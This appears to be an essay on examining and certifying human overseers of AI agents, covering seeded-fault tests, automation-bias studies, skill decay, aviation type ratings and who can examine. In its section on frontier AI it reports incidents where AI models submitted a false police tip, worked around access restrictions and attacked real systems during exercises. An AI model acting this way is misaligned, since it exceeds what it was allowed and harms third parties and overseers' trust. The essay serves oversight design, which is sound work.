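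Quentin's ratings of the same output vary almost as much as his ratings of different outputs, so his employer shouldn't rely on them. The examiner learned this without knowing which outputs were dangerous.

Priya's high score proves much less. She might be judging the outputs by their length, which has nothing to do with risk. A short program that counted lines would give each output the same score every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that the two qualities are necessary for expertise but don't guarantee it. The index is therefore better for rejecting candidates than for certifying them.

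### Planting the errors

In a seeded-fault test, the examiner plants errors for the candidate to find. Because the examiner knows where the errors are, marking the test is as simple as measuring a pilot's landing was in 1910. The examiner must count false alarms as well as errors found, because a candidate who flags everything will find every error.

Suppose two candidates each review 120 outputs, of which 20 contain planted errors and 100 are sound.

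| | Errors caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Candidate B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2.2 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The formula is

$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of sound outputs flagged})$$

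where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Candidate A this is $1.28 - (-0.25)$, or about 1.5. For Candidate B it is $0.52 - (-1.64)$, or about 2.2.

Candidate B is therefore better at telling errors from sound work, although she caught fewer errors. If her employer asked her to be more suspicious, the standard model predicts that she could catch 90% of the errors, as A does, while wrongly flagging about 19% of the sound outputs, compared with A's 40%.

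As they work now, either A or B might be the better choice. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a serious error. In 10,000 outputs, A would catch nine of the ten errors and raise about 4,000 false alarms, and B would catch seven and raise about 500. A catches two more errors but raises about 3,500 more false alarms, so he is the better choice only if a missed error does more than about 1,750 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is very unlikely for someone checking the wording of marketing emails, but it might be true for someone guarding a power grid.

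The test is also too short to rank the candidates with confidence. Their d′ scores differ by about 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.54, so the difference could easily be due to luck. Candidate A caught 18 of 20 errors, but from that we can be 95% confident only that he catches more than about 72% of such errors.

An employer might want to be 95% confident that an overseer catches at least 95% of errors. If her true rate were exactly 95%, her chance of catching every one of $n$ errors would be $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at 59 errors:

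$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

She therefore has to catch all 59 errors. To allow one miss, the examiner needs 93 errors. Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, because an overseer who really catches 99% of errors would still miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time.

The pass mark at least has a clear meaning, because it depends on how many missed errors the deployer can tolerate, not on estimates like those in the Angoff method. The test also takes a manageable amount of time. If one output in six contains an error, the candidate has to review 354 outputs, which takes about six hours at one a minute.

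### How planted errors differ from real ones

One output in six is far more than most overseers meet at work, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An overseer who catches 59 out of 59 in an examination could therefore do much worse at work.

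Airports deal with this by testing screeners during ordinary work. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener doesn't know when. A company could similarly plant errors in its agents' outputs, provided that it removed every one before it reached a customer. But at one planted error a day, 59 trials would take nearly three months of working days, and the company may have changed the model by then.

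Real errors may also look nothing like the planted ones. Suppose Candidate B, who catches 70% of planted errors, also finds seven real errors in a month's work. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about ten and she missed three. If real errors are harder to find and she catches only 35% of them, there were about 20 and she missed 13, but her score on the planted errors would be the same.

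Testing overseers on errors from past incidents helps measure their competence, but it leaves out the subtle errors that everyone missed, which an employer most wants them to catch.

### When experts are the only answer key

Some oversight requires judging quality rather than correctness, such as deciding which research projects proposed by AI agents are worth doing. Examiners can't easily test this by planting a bad idea that looks as convincing as a good one, so they have to compare the candidate's choices with those of experts.

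Baig, Joren and Benton's "TASTE" (August 2026) gives some idea of how well measuring competence this early might work. Their test contains 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and experts labelled the better proposal in each pair. They estimate that humans match the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model they tested reached 60%.

An examination like this could keep out people with no judgement. With a pass mark of 59 out of 92, fewer than one in a hundred people who guessed would pass, and fewer than one in a hundred people who matched the labels at the typical human rate would fail.

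It would be much worse at recognising someone unusually good. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, each label comes from one expert, and experts make mistakes independently. If two of them agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A candidate who was always right would lose about 12 marks out of 92 for disagreeing with experts who were wrong. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often than their agreement suggests, and that candidate would lose more marks.

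## Does training make better overseers, and does it last when the model changes?

An employer whose overseer misses too many planted errors will probably send her on a course. That makes sense only if such courses work and she is still good at the job after the developer replaces the model. Most experiments so far have tested doctors, and even doctors with some training often accepted an AI system's mistakes.

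Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to judge whether a ligament was torn in each of 200 knee scans. Each clinician read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The clinicians made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician judged the scan correctly without the AI but incorrectly when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

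The figure sounds worse than it is because it is a share of the few mistakes that remained. Without the AI, the clinicians had made about 1,000 mistakes. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician kept the original answer about three times in four. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's errors would still want a higher rate.

Before the experiment, the researchers told these clinicians how accurate the system had been in an earlier trial, explained its confidence ratings, showed them right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it completely. Everyone got this briefing, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them at all. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similar lack of awareness in 185 medical students. Students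 whose accuracy changed after they used AI, for better or worse, rated it as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. An employer therefore learns little by asking overseers whether the AI ever misleads them.

A longer course did not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians.

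Physicians with sound chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty recommendations in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the faulty recommendations lowered scores only in those three cases, scores there were about 28 points lower. Use of the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

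This trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians from bad advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against.

Few trials compare how well trained and untrained people oversee AI. The closest from 2026 is *Train Yourself as an LLM*, which recruited 313 American adults and had some of them play the part of a language model in training. Those participants reported higher AI literacy than the control group (55.2 points against 51.4). But the trial was designed to study literacy and persuasion, and a higher questionnaire score is weak evidence that someone would catch a wrong diagnosis. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, found four that propose education or training. The reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they work.

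A large employer could fill this gap cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of its new overseers, giving everyone the same seeded-fault test, and then training the rest.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

The simplest training is a warning that the system makes mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of the paper's two studies, participants read the model's answers, researched the questions online, and became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays have also followed wrong AI advice after being told that the system was unreliable.

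*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes doesn't include the assistant's error rate. If users give the notice little weight, its effect should be small and fade as they see the assistant get things right. This prediction comes from a model of how people learn, but it fits these results.

Experiencing a failure seems to work better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a simulated spacecraft whose life support developed faults. An automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The 24 participants, all engineering students, were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, half of them also encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

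In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then began to fail. The table shows how many people missed a fault when the alarm did not sound.

| | Only told about failures | Had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

Most people in the first group caught up after one real failure. But when the aid later raised an alarm and gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, and those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues also describe, people met wrong diagnoses during practice instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

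Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger version with 88 students. At the end of the session, 20.4% of those who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed one, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one at the start. Only 11 people made this mistake, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the earlier work.

Five of those 11 had called up all the readings that proved the aid wrong, but most of the five apparently didn't take in what they saw. An employer that audits its overseers by which logs they open would have given all five a perfect score.

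These experiments support training overseers of AI agents through drills with staged failures rather than lectures about failure. They also suggest that a course has to stage each important kind of failure, because an overseer who has practised catching agents that delete files may be no more alert to an agent that reports success on a job it never finished. The instructor should also explain each failure, since novices may learn little from unexplained errors, according to *Verification Learning Theory*.

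Teaching people where a particular model tends to fail is cheaper than a drill and more specific than a warning. An earlier attempt by other researchers did not make people more accurate at answering general-knowledge questions with a language model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly distrust the model and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people which questions they would use the model for, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures.

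The improvement was uneven. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied a description to questions it did not fit. The study had no untrained group, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the gain.

There is no good evidence that any of these methods works with the AI models of late 2026. The spacecraft experiments are more than fifteen years old and used a simple aid, and the study by Stringham and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Some current courses do include AI failures. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor gave 22 experienced readers a ten-minute video and 100 cases showing both the AI's decision and the correct answer. That format is sensible, but the study was about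 AI in screening and did not compare readers with and without the training.

### Subject knowledge, time and authority

Knowing the subject seems to protect people from wrong AI suggestions more than knowing about AI does, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

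*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also suggests that training helps. Among 20 trainee radiologists judging written cases, those with a higher level of training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered hard questions after seeing a model's two best guesses. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and those who rejected it still answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. More scepticism would have helped them very little without more knowledge. It would help more where the overseer only has to stop the system and call somebody else.

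*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that both experts and beginners stop monitoring automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this, since some people still followed wrong advice after training, but they suggest that training can make the mistake rarer.

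In the knee study, clinicians from outside sports medicine took 16.1 seconds per scan without the AI and 8.9 seconds with it, while the specialists hardly sped up. A hospital that buys AI to save time may raise its targets to match the faster readings, which would leave no time for checking. More time would not completely solve the problem, since the Pakistani physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

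There is less evidence on authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Check the box!*, an experiment in which people used AI to choose job applicants, found that those who checked less made worse decisions, and that the organisation's arrangements and the software's design both affected the problem. Neither source compares giving overseers more authority with giving them more training.

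Nobody seems to have tested whether working conditions matter more than knowledge. An overseer needs subject knowledge to use extra time well, and even an expert can't apply hers with only 15 seconds per answer. An employer that has money for one improvement should first find out whether its overseers lack time or knowledge. It could give a few of them twice the time on the same seeded-fault test. If they catch many more errors, the workload is the problem, and a course would be a poor use of the money.

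### Type ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-developed way of deciding how much a qualified person must relearn when the machine changes. An American pilot who commands a large aircraft or a jet needs a type rating, a qualification for that type in addition to the general licence. She earns it by training on the type and passing a practical test, often in a simulator. A pilot who moves between versions of the same type may need only "differences" training, which covers what has changed.

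The FAA decides how thorough that training must be. On its scale, level A lets pilots learn the differences from written material, level B allows a computer course, and level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The system avoids a lot of unnecessary retraining, but it depends on someone correctly judging how much the change matters.

Boeing wanted pilots of its previous 737s to need only level B training for the 737 MAX, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator sessions. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

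The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The FAA's training specialists believed that MCAS would act only in rare high-speed conditions, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' training. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this change.

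In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA then sent written warnings, with instructions to switch off the motor that moves the tail surface. In March 2019 a similar failure hit an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. Its crew switched off the motor but apparently could not move the surface by hand at that speed, and turned the power back on. All 157 people on board died. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and a redesigned MCAS that compared two sensors.

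The redesign suggests that training was not the whole problem. Ordinary simulator sessions would not have prepared the Lion Air crew unless the instructors had known about MCAS and staged that failure. The case is still a strong warning against basing a training decision on a description of the change from a manufacturer with money at stake.

An AI developer has a similar interest in calling its new model a drop-in replacement. Customers will be inclined to agree, because retraining their overseers costs money. Even an honest developer may not know how the new model behaves on one customer's invoices, so the customer should measure the difference itself by giving both models the same jobs.

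Suppose a company runs the same 500 old invoices through its current model and a new one. The current model makes 40 errors, 25 of them in dates. The new one makes 15, but 12 of those are in currency conversion, which the current model handles well. An overseer who has learned to check dates could miss most of the new model's errors, but the company might skip her training because it assumes a better model needs less oversight. Her differences training could be a morning on currency conversion, with examples from the 500 invoices.

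Work by Stringham and colleagues suggests that failures can change substantially from one model to the next. They looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Three versions of Claude 3 had four, seven and seven. A course on the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 would have taught students several rules that no longer applied to GPT-4o.

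### Losing practice as the machine improves

A qualification can also go out of date because the person is out of practice. Reactor operators were getting less practice as plants grew larger, so a 1973 rule required them to retrain. Until then, according to the NRC's history of operator licensing, they had renewed their licences every two years by showing that they had worked safely and competently, which they could do without having recently practised anything difficult. The new requalification programmes included lectures and on-the-job training, and could use simulators. The regulator required more training because the machines needed less intervention, whereas most managers would do the opposite when a better AI model arrives.

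Overseers of AI could get out of practice faster, because the system often takes over the work that taught them to judge it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article is an opinion piece and has no data on lawyers.

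The best-known data come from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The measured drop was six percentage points, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about two to ten.

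*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in bowel screening, advises caution because the study was observational. The doctors may simply have been more tired in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients may also have differed. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, down from 28.4% without it in the earlier period. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one would expect the rate with AI to be at least that high.

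Three months is also a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. She may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which she could probably reverse more quickly. The study is a good reason to watch for loss of skill in AI overseers, but not good evidence of how fast it happens. An employer can check by having each overseer do some of the work without AI every month and comparing the results with her earlier results. These sessions would also give her some of the practice she is missing.

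### How far behind an examination falls

Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months, and a certifying body takes twelve months to write a syllabus based on the model released the day it starts. When the first candidates sit the examination, it is four models behind. If the body uses the syllabus for a year and issues two-year certificates, the gap keeps growing.

| | Months since the writers started | Generations behind |
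|---|---|---|
| First examination | 12 | 4 |
| Last examination under this syllabus | 24 | 8 |
| Last certificate expires | 48 | 16 |

Three months is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic's two runs at Fermat's Last Theorem were about that far apart and the second used a newer model.

How long training stays useful depends on how much of the syllabus is still true after each new model release. If 95% of its content about the model stays accurate each time, about 81% is still accurate after four releases and 66% after eight. If only 80% stays accurate each time, the figures are 41% and 17%. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this rate, but a certifying body could estimate it by running its own exercises on each new model and counting how many still produce the failure they were meant to teach.

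The calculation applies only to facts about the model. The procedure for withdrawing an agent's access to a database depends on the company's own systems and may not change for years.

### Keeping a qualification current

A short validity period is the easiest remedy to write into a rule. To keep every certificate within one generation of the model it was based on, the body in this example would have to write the syllabus, use it and let the certificates expire, all in less than six months. It would then need to examine everyone at least twice a year, and it may be unable to keep up. In 1983 internal auditors at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reported that the agency had held no requalification examinations and had approved renewals automatically to avoid a large backlog. Senior staff replied that the problems were less serious than the auditors claimed. Even so, automatic renewal gives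 the public false assurance.

A certificate that expired after a fixed period, such as six months, would also force people to retest when nothing had changed, and would leave them qualified for months on a model that behaved quite differently.

Retesting on each major release avoids both faults. The full seeded-fault test, with 59 planted errors among 354 outputs, takes about six hours, so four releases a year would take about 24 hours of each overseer's time, or between 1% and 2% of a working year. That is a tolerable amount of time for an important job, although somebody also has to prepare 59 new, realistic errors for each release.

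A shorter test could cover only the kinds of error that have changed. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 18, someone who catches 95% of such errors would pass about 92% of the time, and someone who catches 70% would pass less than 4% of the time. If one output in six contained an error, the test would take two hours. A measured change in the errors should trigger a retest, rather than the developer's decision to call an update "major", because a small update can matter more to one company than a new model does.

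The cheapest remedy is to test skills that don't depend on the model, because the examination can stay the same for years. These skills include stopping a system and restoring a safe state, knowing the subject well enough to do the work unaided, and reaching one's own conclusion before looking at the AI's. Subject knowledge is also better supported by evidence. But an examination limited to these skills would pass an overseer who doesn't know how the new model's errors differ from the old one's, and so still checks the dates when the new model gets the currencies wrong.

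An American pilot's certificate does not expire, but a type rating covers only one type of aircraft, and an airline captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year. AI overseers could have a similar arrangement. A certificate for the lasting skills might run for several years, as long as the holder kept doing some work unaided. The holder's permission to oversee a particular model on a particular task would end when the company switched to a new model, unless a comparison showed that the new model made nearly the same errors.

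The company would then need time to compare the errors, run the drills and retest its overseers before relying on a new model. It can't count on having that time if the developer withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one. Before signing the contract, a deployer that takes requalification seriously should therefore negotiate an overlap of some weeks when both models are available.

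## Who can examine the first candidates?

A company that retests its overseers on a new model needs someone to plant the errors, judge the borderline answers and sign the result. That person should be qualified too. But if only certified overseers may certify others, nobody can examine the first candidates, so the scheme can never start.

The first examiners need to be competent, but they can be competent without holding a certificate. Wilbur Wright had been flying for six years when the Aéro-Club de France gave him one of its first certificates. ISO/IEC 17024 requires examiners to be competent but doesn't require them to hold the certificate they award. A new certifying body still needs evidence that its first examiners are competent, and it can't get that evidence from its own examination.

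A public record of success can serve as evidence, as it did for the French club's first sixteen pilots. Such a record is harder to rely on with AI, because few people can tell how much an operator contributed to a project's success.

A certifying body can also borrow people from a related field, as general surgeons did when they asked gynaecologists to assist at their first keyhole gallbladder operations. A security engineer, for example, knows how to tell that someone has misused an account, but may not know how persuasive an AI agent's explanation of its own behaviour can be.

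Outsiders can judge a result they couldn't achieve themselves, as officials did when they measured how far a pilot had landed from his chosen spot. This approach suits a test of whether a candidate can stop an AI system. For subtler skills, peers can review one another, as nuclear plant owners did through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Peers notice things that outsiders miss, but they may go easy on a colleague who will later review them.

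A body could combine these methods by putting people of different backgrounds on one panel. Suppose each examiner judges a candidate correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. Five people who all learned from the same developer's documentation would share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Varying the examiners' backgrounds may therefore improve accuracy more than adding examiners.

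The founders can also test one another. A body with twenty founders could split them into two groups and have each group write a seeded-fault test for the other. Each group knows which errors it planted, so its members can mark the answers without being recognised experts. A founder who misses most of the errors shouldn't examine anyone. Passing is weaker evidence about a founder's competence, since both groups may have failed to think of the same kinds of error.

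### Who knows most about frontier AI?

Developers' employees have the best claim to examine the first candidates, because they use each model before the public does and can read logs that outsiders never see. But Anthropic's reports from 2026 show that its staff still had much to learn about overseeing its models.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid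 sending forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An examination for operators would cover writing instructions, and one for overseers would cover noticing when an agent does something it shouldn't. Anthropic's staff fell short at both. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. Other models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.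 Anthropic looked for these cases and published them, but a developer that has published none may not have looked for any.

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The staff's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

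Anthropic's staff also changed their explanation. On 30 July they had called the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets believing that everything was a simulation. Six weeks later they concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. If they had set an examination question in July about why the models attacked, the answer they marked as correct would have been out of date by September.

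Anthropic's human reviewers made mistakes too. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms. Developers' staff can still be examiners, since nobody else has seen so many failures, but these mistakes are a good reason to have somebody else check their answers.

Government institutes don't sell models, and they can test those of several developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the most experienced, but its testing has also gone wrong. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's generally released models have, and it switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment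 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

Independent evaluators have a similar mix of strengths and failures. The Decoder reports that a miscommunication between Anthropic and the evaluation company Irregular left models with full internet access in the incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic asked METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, to investigate independently. Evaluators design tests professionally, so they are well suited to planting faults. But they mostly test models and may never have watched an overseer at work.

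Heavy users know the work best. A billing manager who has run AI agents for a year has seen hundreds of real bills go wrong and can tell whether an exercise resembles her job. But she may have used only one developer's models, and her success may be due to the model rather than to her skill.

These groups could divide the work. A developer's engineer would describe failures that have happened, an evaluator would reproduce them in an exercise, and an experienced user would judge whether an overseer could reasonably have caught them. Letting the engineer also vote on who passes would raise a question of independence.

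### When the examiners have products to sell

An examination can give a developer a sales advantage even if every question in it is reasonable. Suppose a developer writes half the syllabus for overseers. Its staff would write about the tools they know, without any bad intent, so in one exercise candidates might have to use that developer's control panel to pause a team of agents. People used to a rival's panel would do worse. Employers would then find it easier to hire certified staff for the first developer's product, and would buy more of it.

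Licensing boards have also protected their own trades more openly. North Carolina's dental board, where dentists held most of the seats, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates can be immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

In a 2015 review, the White House, the Treasury and the Department of Labor found that stricter occupational licensing was linked to better quality in only two of 12 studies, but to higher prices in nine of 11. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

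Fewer overseers could mean worse oversight. If a licensing requirement cut their number by a fifth and the amount of AI output stayed the same, each remaining overseer would have 25% more to check. An overseer who had 60 seconds for each output would then have 48. Licensing would have to make overseers noticeably better at spotting errors to make up for the lost time.

Most of this research compares stricter with looser rules in established trades, so it may be a poor guide to a first minimum standard in a new and dangerous one. The licensing of American midwives between 1900 and 1940 is a closer comparison, because many of them had little formal training. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. This modest improvement suggests that a basic requirement can help even where later additions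 mainly raise prices.

Early standards have also often needed the industry's knowledge. The first American flying regulations came out of conferences with pilots and manufacturers, and the reactor crew at Hallam learned from the people who had designed the plant. A body that excluded developers entirely would have to guess how their models fail. A better arrangement would let developers supply facts and comment on drafts, while people with no stake in any developer choose the questions and set the pass mark. The body could also try every exercise on at least two developers' models and drop any exercise that only one company's customers can pass.

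### Who certifies the checkers?

Britain has gone some way towards creating a profession of AI checkers with its plan for AI assurance, which means assessing whether a system is safe and works as intended. Assurance auditors inspect a system or company from time to time, while overseers have to catch and stop failures during the work. But the auditors could one day judge whether a company's overseers are competent.

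*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 12,500 people already work in AI assurance. The department found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

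The department considered certifying individuals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms. It thought certifying individuals was the most promising place to start. It objected to certifying methods partly because this might imply "consensus where it does not exist". The same objection applies to an examination for individuals, which also needs agreed answers. The department partly accepted this, since it thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body and began with a consortium to work out which skills auditors need.

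The British government announced the consortium in June 2026. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the other core members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, and a list of the information auditors need from the companies they inspect. It will consider existing frameworks from the related fields of cybersecurity, data science and internal audit.

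The consortium's published list of core members includes no AI developer. Companies that build, buy and deploy AI can advise it through a group led by the trade association techUK. This is a sensible way to use industry's knowledge if the core members know enough to recognise self-interested advice. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a future certification scheme will probably start with AI auditing. When the consortium began, there was no agreed framework of the skills an AI auditor needs.

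ISACA, the IT auditors' association, already sells a certificate in AI auditing. The exam is multiple-choice, so it can test what an auditor knows about AI but not whether she would notice that a company's seeded-fault test is too easy.

ISACA's chief executive, Erik Prusch, has given a reason to treat any current syllabus as provisional. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), he says companies needed several years to learn what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting law of 2002, required of them. Those companies had a law to follow, whereas AI has no settled framework. Prusch's organisation sells compliance qualifications, so he has an interest in making the task sound large, but the comparison is reasonable.

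UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation gives customers some assurance that a certifying body is impartial and consistent. But checkers who are further removed from the people overseeing the AI examine procedures more and learn less about whether those people can catch a mistake.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets higher requirements for the people who test models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and proper information security. For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate, three years' relevant work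 or, if the field is too new for that, three years in another field with transferable skills.

A developer need not use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. It might, for example, hold a public call open for 20 working days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable, because there are few qualified evaluators, but it weakens the check where expertise is scarcest. The developer also appoints the evaluator, who may hope for more work.

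The most specific standard for evaluators may be the one Anthropic introduced in August 2026 for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must isolate the test from the internet by default, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor it continuously. Before the test, they should also have the model try to break out under close human supervision. An inspector could check each of these steps in an afternoon. But Anthropic wrote the rules for testers of its own models, and it decides who gets access. A public body could adopt the same rules and apply them to every developer.

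### Can regulators hire enough people?

Regulators have some of the expertise they need, but the published figures are incomplete. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff. Some are lawyers and policy officials rather than technical specialists, and their job does not include examining individual overseers.

EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* reported in October 2026 that hundreds of people had applied for two posts at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One covers research on AI agents, and the other involves leading about 70 employees who secure the FCA's own technology. Neither is an inspector's post, but the number of applicants suggests that a regulator can attract candidates.

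An agency hiring its first examiner of AI overseers will find it hard to choose among several hundred applicants, because there is no established test of the skill it wants. It could give a shortlist of candidates a seeded-fault test, in which they look for deliberately planted faults, and then watch each candidate examine a volunteer. Otherwise it will probably rely on degrees and famous employers.

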